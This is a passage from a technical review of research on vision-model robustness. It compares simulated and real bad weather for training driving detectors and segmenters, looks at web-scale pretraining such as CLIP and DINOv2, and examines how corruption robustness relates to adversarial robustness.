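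| Training images | Clear | Simulated fog, 150 m | Simulated fog, mixed | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33.5 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Fog, 150 m | 29.3 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 6.3 |
| Fog, mixed | 30.8 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 5.9 |

In simulated fog, training on fog raised scores by five or six points. In real fog, the detector that had never trained on fog scored slightly higher than the others. The differences are larger than the variation between training runs, but all three scores are so low that something other than fog must be causing most of the errors. A new camera, different roads and different labelling habits probably all contribute. Training on Multifog KITTI, an older simulation based on 7,481 photographs from the KITTI driving dataset, didn't help in real fog either. Detectors trained on it scored 6.0, the same as detectors trained on the clear originals.

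Clear2Fog then tested whether training on simulated fog prepares detectors for real fog. Detectors already trained on simulated fog were trained further on roughly 800 real foggy photographs and tested on about 170 others. Detectors trained directly on the real photographs scored 25.5, about four times as high as any detector trained only on Waymo images, though on a smaller test set.

| Trained first on | mAP, usual learning rate | mAP, ten times the usual rate |
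|---|---|---|
| No simulated fog | 25.5 | – |
| Clear2Fog, 150 m | 24.5 | 25.7 |
| Clear2Fog, mixed | 24.9 | 26.1 |
| Multifog KITTI | 23.6 | 26.7 |

At the usual learning rate, pretraining on simulated fog made the final detector worse, but at ten times that rate it improved the detector by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The developers think that larger updates let the network unlearn behavior it learned from the simulation, which small updates leave in place.

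Even the gain of 1.2 points is doubtful evidence for simulated fog. The developers compared learning rates by their scores on the test photographs, which favours whichever rate happened to suit them, and the detector without simulated fog apparently kept its usual rate. They also did not test a detector trained first on the clear Waymo images, so it is unclear whether the fog helped or whether the 270,000 extra street scenes would have helped just as much without it.

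Realism again did not predict how useful the pictures were for training. Twenty-two volunteers judged Clear2Fog's pictures more realistic than Multifog KITTI's in 93% of comparisons, but training on Multifog KITTI's pictures produced the best detector in the table. When the developers gave both programs the same source photographs and distance estimates, Multifog KITTI still scored slightly higher, 27.9 against 27.2 for the better Clear2Fog version, though scores varied by more than a point between runs.

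*Weather-Aware Object Detection Transformer for Domain Adaptation* (Gharatappeh, Yasaei Sekeh and Dhiman, 2025) tested three changes to RT-DETR, a fast object detector, using simulated fog. None consistently beat the original detector. In one, a network given a foggy picture learned to match the internal features of a network given the clear version. The other two fed information from a clear and a foggy picture into the detector together.

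### Generated weather against real weather

A comparison is cleaner when the clear, simulated and real pictures all come from the same camera and region. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) did this in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* using ACDC, the Swiss driving dataset. They trained every network on ACDC's clear pictures and added different kinds of bad-weather pictures.

The simplest simulated weather was an overlay on an existing picture. The fog overlay, for example, fades the colours and scatters 2,000 pale, half-transparent blobs over the picture without regard to distance. The most elaborate method used several programs in sequence. CARLA, a driving simulator, replayed the same traffic in clear and bad weather to produce perfectly matched pairs of pictures. A generative network learned from these pairs to turn clear scenes into foggy, rainy or dark ones, and then converted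 real clear-weather photographs from the ACDC dataset. Some versions added a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise, to make the simulator's pictures look more like photographs.

For segmentation, Shapiro and colleagues used REIN, which builds on a very large pretrained network. The "generated" row combines the overlays with pictures from the generators. All scores are mIoU on real photographs.

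| Added to the clear pictures | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 | 78.6 |
| Overlays | 83.3 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 60.6 | 78.2 |
| Overlays and generated weather | 83.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 60.5 | 81.7 |
| Real bad weather | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 | 78.8 |

Training on simulated pictures did not improve segmentation in fog and added less than a point in rain and snow. It helped more at night, where the gain was well over half of that from real night pictures. Real snow pictures raised the score in snow by 5.6 points, about six times the gain from simulated ones. The elaborate generators beat overlays by no more than a tenth of a point in any of the four bad conditions. Shapiro and colleagues report an overall gain of 1.4 points, but the largest gain was in clear weather, and the score over the bad-weather pictures alone rose only from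 75.1 to 75.5.

For detection, training on the best generated pictures gave an average precision of 33.9 on ACDC's bad-weather photographs, compared with 33.3 for overlays. Adding the real photographs gave 39.1. Weather doesn't explain all of that advantage, because the real photographs also showed new streets and cars, while the simulated ones repeated the clear scenes in different weather.

Shapiro and colleagues then added one condition at a time to see which pictures helped with which weather. The table gives the detector's average precision on real photographs.

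| Added to the clear pictures | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fog | 44.6 | 31.9 | 39.8 |
| Real rain | 51.1 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Real snow | 51.4 | 34.2 | 44.5 |
| Real night | 46.2 | 32.4 | 37.4 |
| Generated fog | 46.5 | 32.1 | 37.4 |
| Generated rain | 47.2 | 31.9 | 38.2 |
| Generated night | 48.4 | 31.3 | 38.4 |

Training on real rain pictures helped most in rain, and training on real snow pictures helped most in snow. But in fog, training on real snow or rain pictures gave scores more than six points higher than training on real fog pictures, and even generated night scenes did better than real fog pictures.

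The contents of the pictures may explain this. Shapiro and colleagues show that ACDC's foggy photographs contain fewer difficult kinds of object, and that objects are larger on average in the bad-weather photographs than in the clear ones. This also explains why the detector scored much higher in fog than in clear weather (53.0 against 32.3 with all the real pictures). A detector learns little from pictures with few hard objects, whatever the weather. The rain and snow pictures probably contained harder examples, along with some of the grey light and low contrast of fog.

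Newer generators learn from real weather instead of using a simulator. For *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) took real driving videos of bad weather, removed the weather to get an approximate clear version, and trained a model to put it back. The model can draw tyre splashes, reflections on wet roads and settled snow, which overlays leave out. Training also rewards it for keeping lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in place, so that the original labels still fit. The improvements they report are in realism and in keeping the scene intact, and the user studies of rain and fog suggest that these may not improve a detector.

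### Why the studies disagree

This table compares the tests on real weather. The last column gives the change in score relative to the same network trained without the simulated pictures.

| Study and task | Simulation | Role in training | Real test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakaridis and colleagues, segmentation | Depth-based fog | Further training after clear images | 101 foggy images | +2.0 to +2.9 |
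| Halder and colleagues, segmentation | Rendered rain | Further training after clear images | 25 rainy images | +6.9 |
| Halder and colleagues, detection | Rendered rain | Further training after clear images | 1,000 rainy images | +1.5 |
| *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, detection | Rendered rain, generated rain or both | Further training after clear images | 609 rainy images | +1.8 to +3.4 |
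| *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, detection | Depth-based fog | Replaced clear images | 1,140 foggy images | −0.2 to −0.6 |
| *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, detection | Depth-based fog | Before training on real fog | About 170 foggy images | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| Shapiro and colleagues, segmentation | Overlays, with or without generated weather | Added to clear images | ACDC fog, rain and snow | −0.2 to +0.9 |

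The type of simulation doesn't explain why training on simulated weather sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Depth-based fog has done both, and overlays did about as well as neural generators when Shapiro and colleagues compared them directly.

How the simulated images are used in training seems to matter more. All the definite gains come from networks trained first on clear-weather images and then a little longer on simulated weather. Clear2Fog's detectors trained only on foggy images and lost three to four points in clear weather. Real fog is often thin, and even in thick fog the nearest cars are almost clear, so a detector that has become worse at clear scenes could lose enough accuracy in thin fog and on nearby cars to offset its gains on distant ones.

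Changing the learning rate can also reverse the result, as it did for Sakaridis and colleagues in segmentation and for Clear2Fog in detection.

Older networks had more to gain as well. The segmentation network that Halder and colleagues used scored less than half as much in real rain as in clear weather. REIN scored higher in ACDC's fog than in ACDC's clear weather before it was trained on any simulated pictures, so it had little to recover in fog. Snow is a fairer test for such a network, and training on simulated pictures raised the score in snow about a sixth as much as training on real ones.

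The gains from training on simulated weather depended most on whether the test weather was real. In the follow-up rain study, rendered rain of 200 millimetres an hour cut the detector's mAP from 34.6 to 20.4, and training on rendered rain brought it back to 31.0, recovering about three quarters of the loss. On real rain, the same training recovered about a fifth of the loss. Clear2Fog's detectors recovered over three quarters of the loss in simulated fog and none of it in real fog. Real test sets differ from the training images in more than weather, so training on simulated rain or fog could not have recovered all of the loss. Still, anyone who tested only on simulated weather would have expected gains several times larger than those on real roads.

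## Does training on more real images help more than augmentation?

More real images usually help more than augmentation, provided that they are also more varied. On natural shifts such as ImageNetV2, only more varied training data has helped repeatedly, though not every time. On simulated corruptions the results are more mixed, and some networks trained with heavy augmentation do about as well as networks trained on a hundred times more photographs. For real weather, the evidence comes mostly from segmentation, where large pre-trained networks do very well, but nobody has fully separated the reasons why.

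### Extra data in the 204-model test

Thirty of the classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested were trained on far more images than ImageNet's 1.28 million. The table lists the effective robustness (accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts) of some of them on ImageNetV2.

| Network | Extra training images | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | A larger version of ImageNet with 11,000 classes | 2.1 points |
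| ResNeXt (several) | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Google's JFT collection, 300 million images | 1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | The same JFT collection | −0.23 points |

The number of images isn't what matters most. The best network used by far the smallest of these collections, and of the two networks trained on JFT, one scored above zero and the other below. EfficientNet-L2 also trained with strong augmentation, so its gain may not be due to the data alone. Its accuracy still fell by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points an ordinary model of the same quality would lose.

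Taori and colleagues also trained classifiers on smaller versions of ImageNet. In one experiment they kept between a half and one thirty-second of the images in each class, and in another they kept only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Accuracy changed with the amount of data, but effective robustness didn't. More of the same kind of photograph therefore seems to make a classifier more accurate without making it more robust. They acknowledge that every subset was smaller than ImageNet, so extra data may improve robustness only above that size.

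Extra data helps more than augmentation on some shifts and less on others. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and toys, the best model with extra data had an effective robustness of 29.1 points, compared with 11.2 for the best DeepAugment model. But on the real blurry photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected, DeepAugment and AugMix together cut a ResNet-50's error by about three points more than pre-training on 14 million images did.

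### Web-scale models on simulated corruptions

Taori and colleagues finished their study before OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million web images to their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph by picking the class name that fits it best, without any training on ImageNet. Its accuracy drops about six percentage points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models.

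ImageNet-C results vary a lot between models of this kind. *DINOv3* compares several of them with the same test, a linear classifier on top of a fixed network. In the ImageNet-C column, lower is better.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 | 80.2% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 66.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 78.6% |
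| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 31.2 | 69.7% |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 | 71.9% |

SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, which learned from captions as CLIP did, are both more accurate than DINOv2 on clean images but less accurate on corrupted ones. Both beat DINOv2 on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, and SigLIP 2 does so by 12 points. So training on a web-scale collection doesn't make a network more robust on every test.

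Part of DINOv2's advantage on corruptions may come from augmentation. The DINO models learn without labels or captions, by producing matching representations for differently cropped, blurred and recoloured copies of the same picture, whereas CLIP trained with little more than random cropping. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because Web-DINO uses much the same method on a far larger and less selective web collection and does worse than DINOv2.

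Most papers report only the average across corruptions, so figures for single weather effects are scarce. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy on ImageNet-C's snow and on the depth-based fog from the 3D corruptions, but not on ImageNet-C's frost or its flat fog.

| Network | Training images | Clean | Snow | Depth-based fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
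| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 80.1% | 44.3% | 58.8% |
| DeiT-III | 1.2 million | 84.6% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 84.5% | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 68.3% | 38.2% | 51.2% |

CLIP keeps 56% of its clean accuracy in snow and 75% in fog, almost the same as ResNet-50 (55% and 73%). DeiT-III, a transformer whose training recipe relies on strong augmentation, matches DINOv2 with about a hundredth as many training images. This would be strong evidence for augmentation if the listed training data were complete. However, some released versions of DeiT-III were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and 84.6% accuracy is rather high for a version that wasn't.

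*SwordBench* found that only Gaussian noise and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across CLIP networks. Snow, fog and frost lowered accuracy more for some networks than others, so one CLIP model's weather score does not reliably predict another's.

### Large pre-trained networks in real bad weather

The best evidence from real weather comes from segmentation on ACDC, the Swiss driving photographs. *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* (2023) introduced Rein, which leaves a large pre-trained network such as DINOv2 unchanged and trains added parameters equal to about 1% of the network's size. After training on Cityscapes, Rein beat the methods it was compared with on both ACDC and Cityscapes images with simulated corruptions.

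Shapiro and colleagues also used Rein. Its only training on driving scenes was on ACDC's clear-weather pictures, yet it did almost as well in real snow as in clear weather, and only night remained a serious problem.

The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested models on street scenes with natural degradation and simulated corruption. One track allowed labelled training images from Cityscapes only, and the other allowed them from several datasets. According to *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (2024), the top two entries in both tracks used networks pre-trained on huge image collections, while the additional labelled datasets brought no improvement over Cityscapes alone. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) describes a DINOv2 network with a basic decoder, fine-tuned on Cityscapes.

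Researchers now often start from such a network. *ICM* (2026) puts DINOv3 into MIC, an established method that learns from labelled Cityscapes scenes and unlabelled ACDC ones, and reports that this alone gives a significantly stronger baseline on ACDC. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) freezes CLIP and DINOv2 and trains only the parts around them.

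A strong backbone doesn't guarantee a strong segmentation network. *U-SEG* (2026) could not get DINOv2 to match an ordinary ResNet-50 on Cityscapes, despite longer training and several ways of freezing the network. On ADE20K, which has much more varied scenes, even a small DINOv2 easily beat the ResNet-50. The paper attributes the Cityscapes result to that dataset's lack of variety. Neither comparison tested performance in bad weather.

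For detection, DINOv3 scored 65.6 mAP on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of shift. Weather is only one of the six, which also include cartoons and tattoos, so the average is weak evidence about snow. No one seems to have compared models trained on web-scale data with models trained with augmentation on plain object classification in real weather.

### Why would more varied data help?

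CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied these one at a time in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the photographs with that text as captions and another on the same photographs with class labels. The two networks were equally robust but much less robust than CLIP, so captions don't explain CLIP's robustness.

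They then did the reverse, keeping CLIP's kind of data and removing nearly all the language. They trained a network on 15 million varied Flickr pictures without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11% or so whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. The two models had about the same effective robustness. Prompts and the training loss also made little difference, which leaves the mixture of images as the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

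*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models trained on any of six web collections were robust to natural shifts, even one trained on only 15 million images, while models trained on captioned ImageNet photographs were not.

The size of the network also matters. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on six families of altered images, including ImageNet-C. They measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify a picture it had got right. Ten times more training data went with a failure rate 3.2 points lower. But larger networks usually train on larger collections, and when Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the failure rate was only 0.5 points lower with ten times more data and 12.5 points lower with a network ten times larger. These estimates are rough because there were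 only 36 models, which differed in many other ways.

They also compared four CLIP models of similar size at ImageNet-C's highest severity. Increasing the training set from 400 million to 2.5 billion images selected in the same way cut the failure rate from 51.6% to 45.5%. A more strictly filtered set of 2 billion images gave 41.6%, and a mixture of 2 billion images from two sources gave 29.6%. The last model, EVA-02, also started from a network already trained by another method, so the variety of its data doesn't fully explain its lead.

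### Have these models already seen fog?

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C contains nothing new for a model trained on web photographs, which include plenty of fog and snow. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures resembling each group, including weather. They also used the features of a CLIP network to measure each benchmark's distance from LAION, which was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own suite of six deliberately strange distortions, such as mosaics and stickers.

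Zimmerli and colleagues assume the opposite, that weather effects are typically absent from standard training sets. Neither group counted the weather images in these sets. The search found foggy pictures in LAION but did not establish how common they are.

Two experiments removed images from CLIP's training data to test how much its robustness depends on what it has seen. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* reports that removing the training images most similar to the test sets barely hurt accuracy on the shifted images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed whole styles instead. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs lost much of their robustness to renditions and sketches, but hardly any on natural test sets. CLIP's robustness therefore seems to depend more on having seen the general type of image than on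 having seen near-copies of the test images.

If weather works like style, removing all the foggy and snowy photographs from the training data would lower accuracy in fog and snow, but neither experiment tried this. Without that test, a good fog score from a network like DINOv3 could mean that it handles unfamiliar haze or that it was trained on many hazy images. Outsiders can't check CLIP's training images for haze because OpenAI never released them. Which explanation is right hardly matters to a carmaker whose cameras will meet the same kind of fog, but it matters a lot for predicting accuracy in conditions that people rarely photograph.

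The remaining explanation is higher accuracy in general. It can't explain the ImageNet-C scores, because SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images but much worse on corrupted ones. It may explain more on natural shifts, since *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* found that CLIP's accuracy on shifted images is usually easier to predict from its accuracy on several ordinary test sets than from its accuracy on ImageNet alone.

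### Training on generated images

If real photographs help because they contain ordinary defects, clean generated images should help less. Singh and colleagues compared networks trained on real images with networks trained only on images from generators such as Stable Diffusion.

| Network | Training images | Clean | Snow | Depth-based fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million real | 80.1% | 44.3% | 58.8% |
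| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 7.1% | 23.2% |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.3% | 38.2% | 51.2% |
| CLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 16.6% | 30.9% |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.5% | 40.4% | 60.5% |

The CLIP model trained on generated pictures keeps 30% of its clean accuracy in snow, while the one trained on real pictures keeps 56%. Singh and colleagues think this is because real collections already contain noise and blur and generated pictures don't, but they didn't test this directly. SynCLR, whose final classifier was trained on real ImageNet photographs, is a partial exception. It does slightly better than the ordinary ResNet-50 in fog and slightly worse in snow.

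More generated images barely helped. Going from 64 million to 371 million raised the share of accuracy that CLIP kept on ImageNet-C from 29% to 31%, while the same increase in real images raised it from 44% to 52%. A mixture of real and generated images totaling 371 million also kept 52%, so generated images could replace some of the real ones without lowering this share. For a classifier trained on 16 million generated images, using varied prompt templates instead of bare class names to generate them raised the share from 42% to 54%.

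### Does augmentation still add anything?

Augmentation can still add a lot after training on many real images when the corruption is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues took a very large CLIP network, pre-trained on two billion images, and trained it further on 336,000 ImageNet photographs altered with their six strange distortions. Its average accuracy on those distortions rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2% on their 16 broad classes. Because they tested the network on the same distortions they trained it on, they treat the result as an upper limit and advise against using it as a recipe.

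Simulated weather has helped networks much less when they already handle real weather. In tests by Shapiro and colleagues, training on both overlays and generated weather raised Rein's score on real bad-weather pictures by less than half a point, far less than training on real bad weather did.

ICM adds a mixing augmentation to the DINOv3 version of MIC and beats earlier methods on ACDC by more than 1.9 points, though the newer backbone may account for some of that gain. It is also trained on unlabelled photographs of real bad weather, so the gain isn't evidence that simulating bad weather helps.

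*Quality Not Quantity* (2022) notes that further training a pre-trained model on one target collection can raise its accuracy there but weaken its robustness elsewhere. Fine-tuning a web-scale model on simulated fog could therefore reduce the robustness that made it worth using, which is one reason to keep the original network frozen, as Rein does.

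## Does training on corruptions protect against adversarial inputs, and does the reverse hold?

Training on noise or other corruptions gives a classifier some protection against very weak adversarial attacks and almost none against stronger ones. Adversarial training improves accuracy on several simulated corruptions of CIFAR-10, but at the usual perturbation budgets it lowers average accuracy on ImageNet-C, and it greatly reduces accuracy in simulated fog on both benchmarks. There is a mathematical reason to expect the two kinds of robustness to go together, but it applies to Gaussian noise, not weather.

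### Why errors in noise imply nearby adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues start with a photograph $x_0$ that a classifier labels correctly. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and the classifier gets a small share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong. Suppose that the errors fill a half-space, meaning that a flat boundary separates them from the images that the classifier gets right. This is the case for a linear classifier. The distance from the photograph to the nearest error is then

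$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $\mu$ of the curve below it. For small $\mu$ that point is negative, so $d$ is positive.

Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it. The noise along any single direction is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier errs when this perpendicular component exceeds $d$, which happens with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$. Setting this probability equal to $\mu$ and solving for $d$ gives the formula.

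With noise of $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of $\mu=1\%$, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image, because 1% of a standard normal distribution lies below −2.33. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noise pattern is much longer, at about $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.5. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of images with this noise and still be wrong on an image that differs from the original by only 0.23, which is about one brightness step out of 255 for each number.

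By the formula, adversarial robustness requires a very low error rate on noisy images. To have no error within 0.5 of an image, the usual $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier would have to misclassify fewer than about three in ten million noisy copies of it at $\sigma=0.1$. Neural networks misclassify far more. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network at $\sigma=0.1$, it misclassified at least one noisy copy in a thousand for about 40% of the test images. By the formula, each of those images has an error within 0.31.

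The argument assumes that the noise doesn't change the correct label and that the decision boundary is flat. Neural networks' boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula works for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction, whether the network had ordinary, noise or adversarial training. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a picture "miniature poodle" at $\sigma=0.08$. The nearest such error should be 0.246 away according to the formula, and the attack found one at 0.189.

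They also show, without any assumption about the boundary, that at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. But adversarial attacks usually start from the clean image, and this bounds only the distance from the noisy ones, so a network can be well protected around clean images and still do poorly in noise. For example, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, got 78.2% right in strong Gaussian noise, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. The digits are nearly pure black and white, so a network can cancel small changes by rounding each pixel to one or the other, but this doesn't help against large changes.

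None of this applies to fog. Gaussian noise is equally likely to push a picture in any direction, so a few errors in noise are enough to show how far away a flat decision boundary is. The benchmark's fog moves a picture a long way toward a cloud map, always in roughly the same kind of direction. A network could therefore misclassify every foggy copy of a photograph without making any errors on images close to the clear original.

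The link with noise offers a practical way to check adversarial defences without running an attack. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that others had already shown to be ineffective because they only hid the gradients that attacks rely on. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, which researchers could have checked before publication.

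### Attacks on networks trained with noise

If training on noise makes a classifier misclassify fewer noisy images, it should also move the nearest misclassified image further from the original. Rusak and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by attacking their noise-trained ResNet-50 networks. One attack could change the image by up to 0.12 in $\ell_2$ norm, and the other could change each pixel value by up to 0.001. The second limit is a quarter of one brightness step and about a thirtieth of the limit usually used on CIFAR-10.

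| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack, 0.12 | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training raised accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack by about ten points without lowering accuracy on clean images. However, the network still classified fewer than a third of the attacked images correctly, even though the changes were too small for a person to see.

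Protection against adversarial attacks also grew far more slowly than tolerance of random noise. Rusak and colleagues measured how large a random noise pattern had to be to change the network's answer. The median size was 39.0 for the ordinary network, 74.8 after training on Gaussian noise and 136.7 after training on the simplest form of learned noise. The last network withstood more than three times as much random noise as the ordinary one, but its accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack was only nine points higher.

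### AugMix and PixMix under attack

AugMix and PixMix are more varied than noise. For *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) collected 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are pictures computed to excite a given part of a neural network as much as possible. The program starts with a training photograph and, half the time, applies an ordinary augmentation to it. It then blends in up to four pictures by adding or multiplying pixel values. Each is either an altered copy of the same photograph or a picture from the collection. The label stays the same.

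The attacks on CIFAR networks used 20 steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The table gives accuracies, converted from the reported error rates.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 under attack | CIFAR-100 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.6% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| AutoAugment | 77.8% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Mixup | 79.0% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
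| AugMix | 87.6% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| PixMix | 90.5% | 17.9% | 7.1% |

PixMix removed almost two thirds of the errors on corrupted images and doubled accuracy under adversarial attack, but only to 17.9%. AutoAugment and Mixup made networks better on corruptions and worse under attack, so better corruption robustness doesn't reliably bring even a small gain in adversarial robustness. On ImageNet, every network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, including the one trained with PixMix, had zero accuracy under the same attack budget.

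Most of PixMix's small adversarial gain seems to come from the feature visualisations. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 4.5% with fractals alone and 8.5% with feature visualisations alone. One possible reason is that researchers make feature visualisations by following a network's gradients, as attackers do, so the visualisations and adversarial inputs may share some patterns.

### A test of independence

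Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained networks on either adversarial or common perturbations and tested them on the other kind. They used ResNet-18 and a small version of ImageNet with five broad classes: birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. The ten common perturbations were Gaussian noise, blur, lower contrast, brightness, colour shifts, periodic artefacts, covered patches, translation, rotation and flipping. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss.

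Training on all ten changes raised the average score on those changes from 0.85 to 0.97. Against PGD with full access to the network, the score rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. When the attack came from a different network, which usually weakens it, the score stayed at 0.73. The attack budgets varied at random between about 1 and 13 brightness steps, so even the weakest attack was several times stronger than the $\ell_\infty$ attack that Rusak and colleagues used. That probably explains why they found a modest gain and this study found none. Corruption training seems to move the nearest errors a very small distance farther from the original image.

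Laugros and colleagues also found no average effect in the other direction. Their adversarially trained networks scored 0.84 or 0.85 on the common changes, the same as the ordinary network. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but it would be more accurate to call them unrelated on average for this list of ten changes, because large gains and losses cancel out. Adversarial training raised the score on Gaussian noise from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96, and on blur from 0.78 to at least 0.91. It lowered the score on contrast from 0.87 to between 0.73 and 0.78, and also lowered the scores on brightness, colour shifts and translation.

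None of these experiments trained a network on ordinary simulated fog or snow and then attacked it with small pixel changes. The closest is the network trained on all ten changes, which include lower contrast, a large part of what the benchmark's fog does to a picture. That network gained no robustness to attacks. Fog training would probably do no better, because it teaches a network to cope with large, smooth changes, while an attack uses tiny changes chosen to fool that particular network.

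### Adversarial training and simulated corruptions

Studies of whether adversarial training protects against corruptions at first seemed to contradict one another. Ford and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released and found that adversarial training raised average accuracy on corruptions by almost five points. Rusak and colleagues tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks and found that average accuracy on corruptions fell by ten points. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five severity levels. The CIFAR-10-C average leaves out Gaussian noise.

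| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C, ordinary | CIFAR-10-C, adversarial | ImageNet-C, ordinary | ImageNet-C, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 76.3% | 80.9% | 39.2% | 29.1% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 27.0% | 19.1% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% | 36.2% | 31.4% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 38.7% | 21.4% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 44.8% | 53.4% |
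| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 32.5% | 24.4% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 68.0% | 51.1% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 45.8% | 5.8% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 39.1% | 7.8% |

The gains and losses on the two datasets are more alike than their averages suggest. On both, results improve for frosted-glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all destroy fine detail. Results for fog and contrast get much worse on both. The main difference is in noise, with a gain of more than 23 points for shot noise on CIFAR-10-C and a loss of eight on ImageNet-C.

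On CIFAR-10-C, most of the improvement on blur was on frosted glass, which gained 29 points. Gaussian blur gained seven points and zoom blur three, but results on defocus and motion blur got slightly worse.

Other adversarially trained networks also lost most of their accuracy in fog. A larger ResNet-152, adversarially trained by other researchers, fell from 49.1% to 4.6% in fog but gained three points in snow. Rusak and colleagues also tested an AlexNet trained against a single pattern that fools the network on most images. It gained one point overall but fell from 18.1% to 4.3% in fog. Adversarial training probably fails in fog because, like noise training, it makes a network rely on broad shapes. But it helped on the real bad-weather photographs in OOD-CV, so the flat, dense fog of ImageNet-C may exaggerate the harm.

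### How the budget and the dataset explain the disagreement

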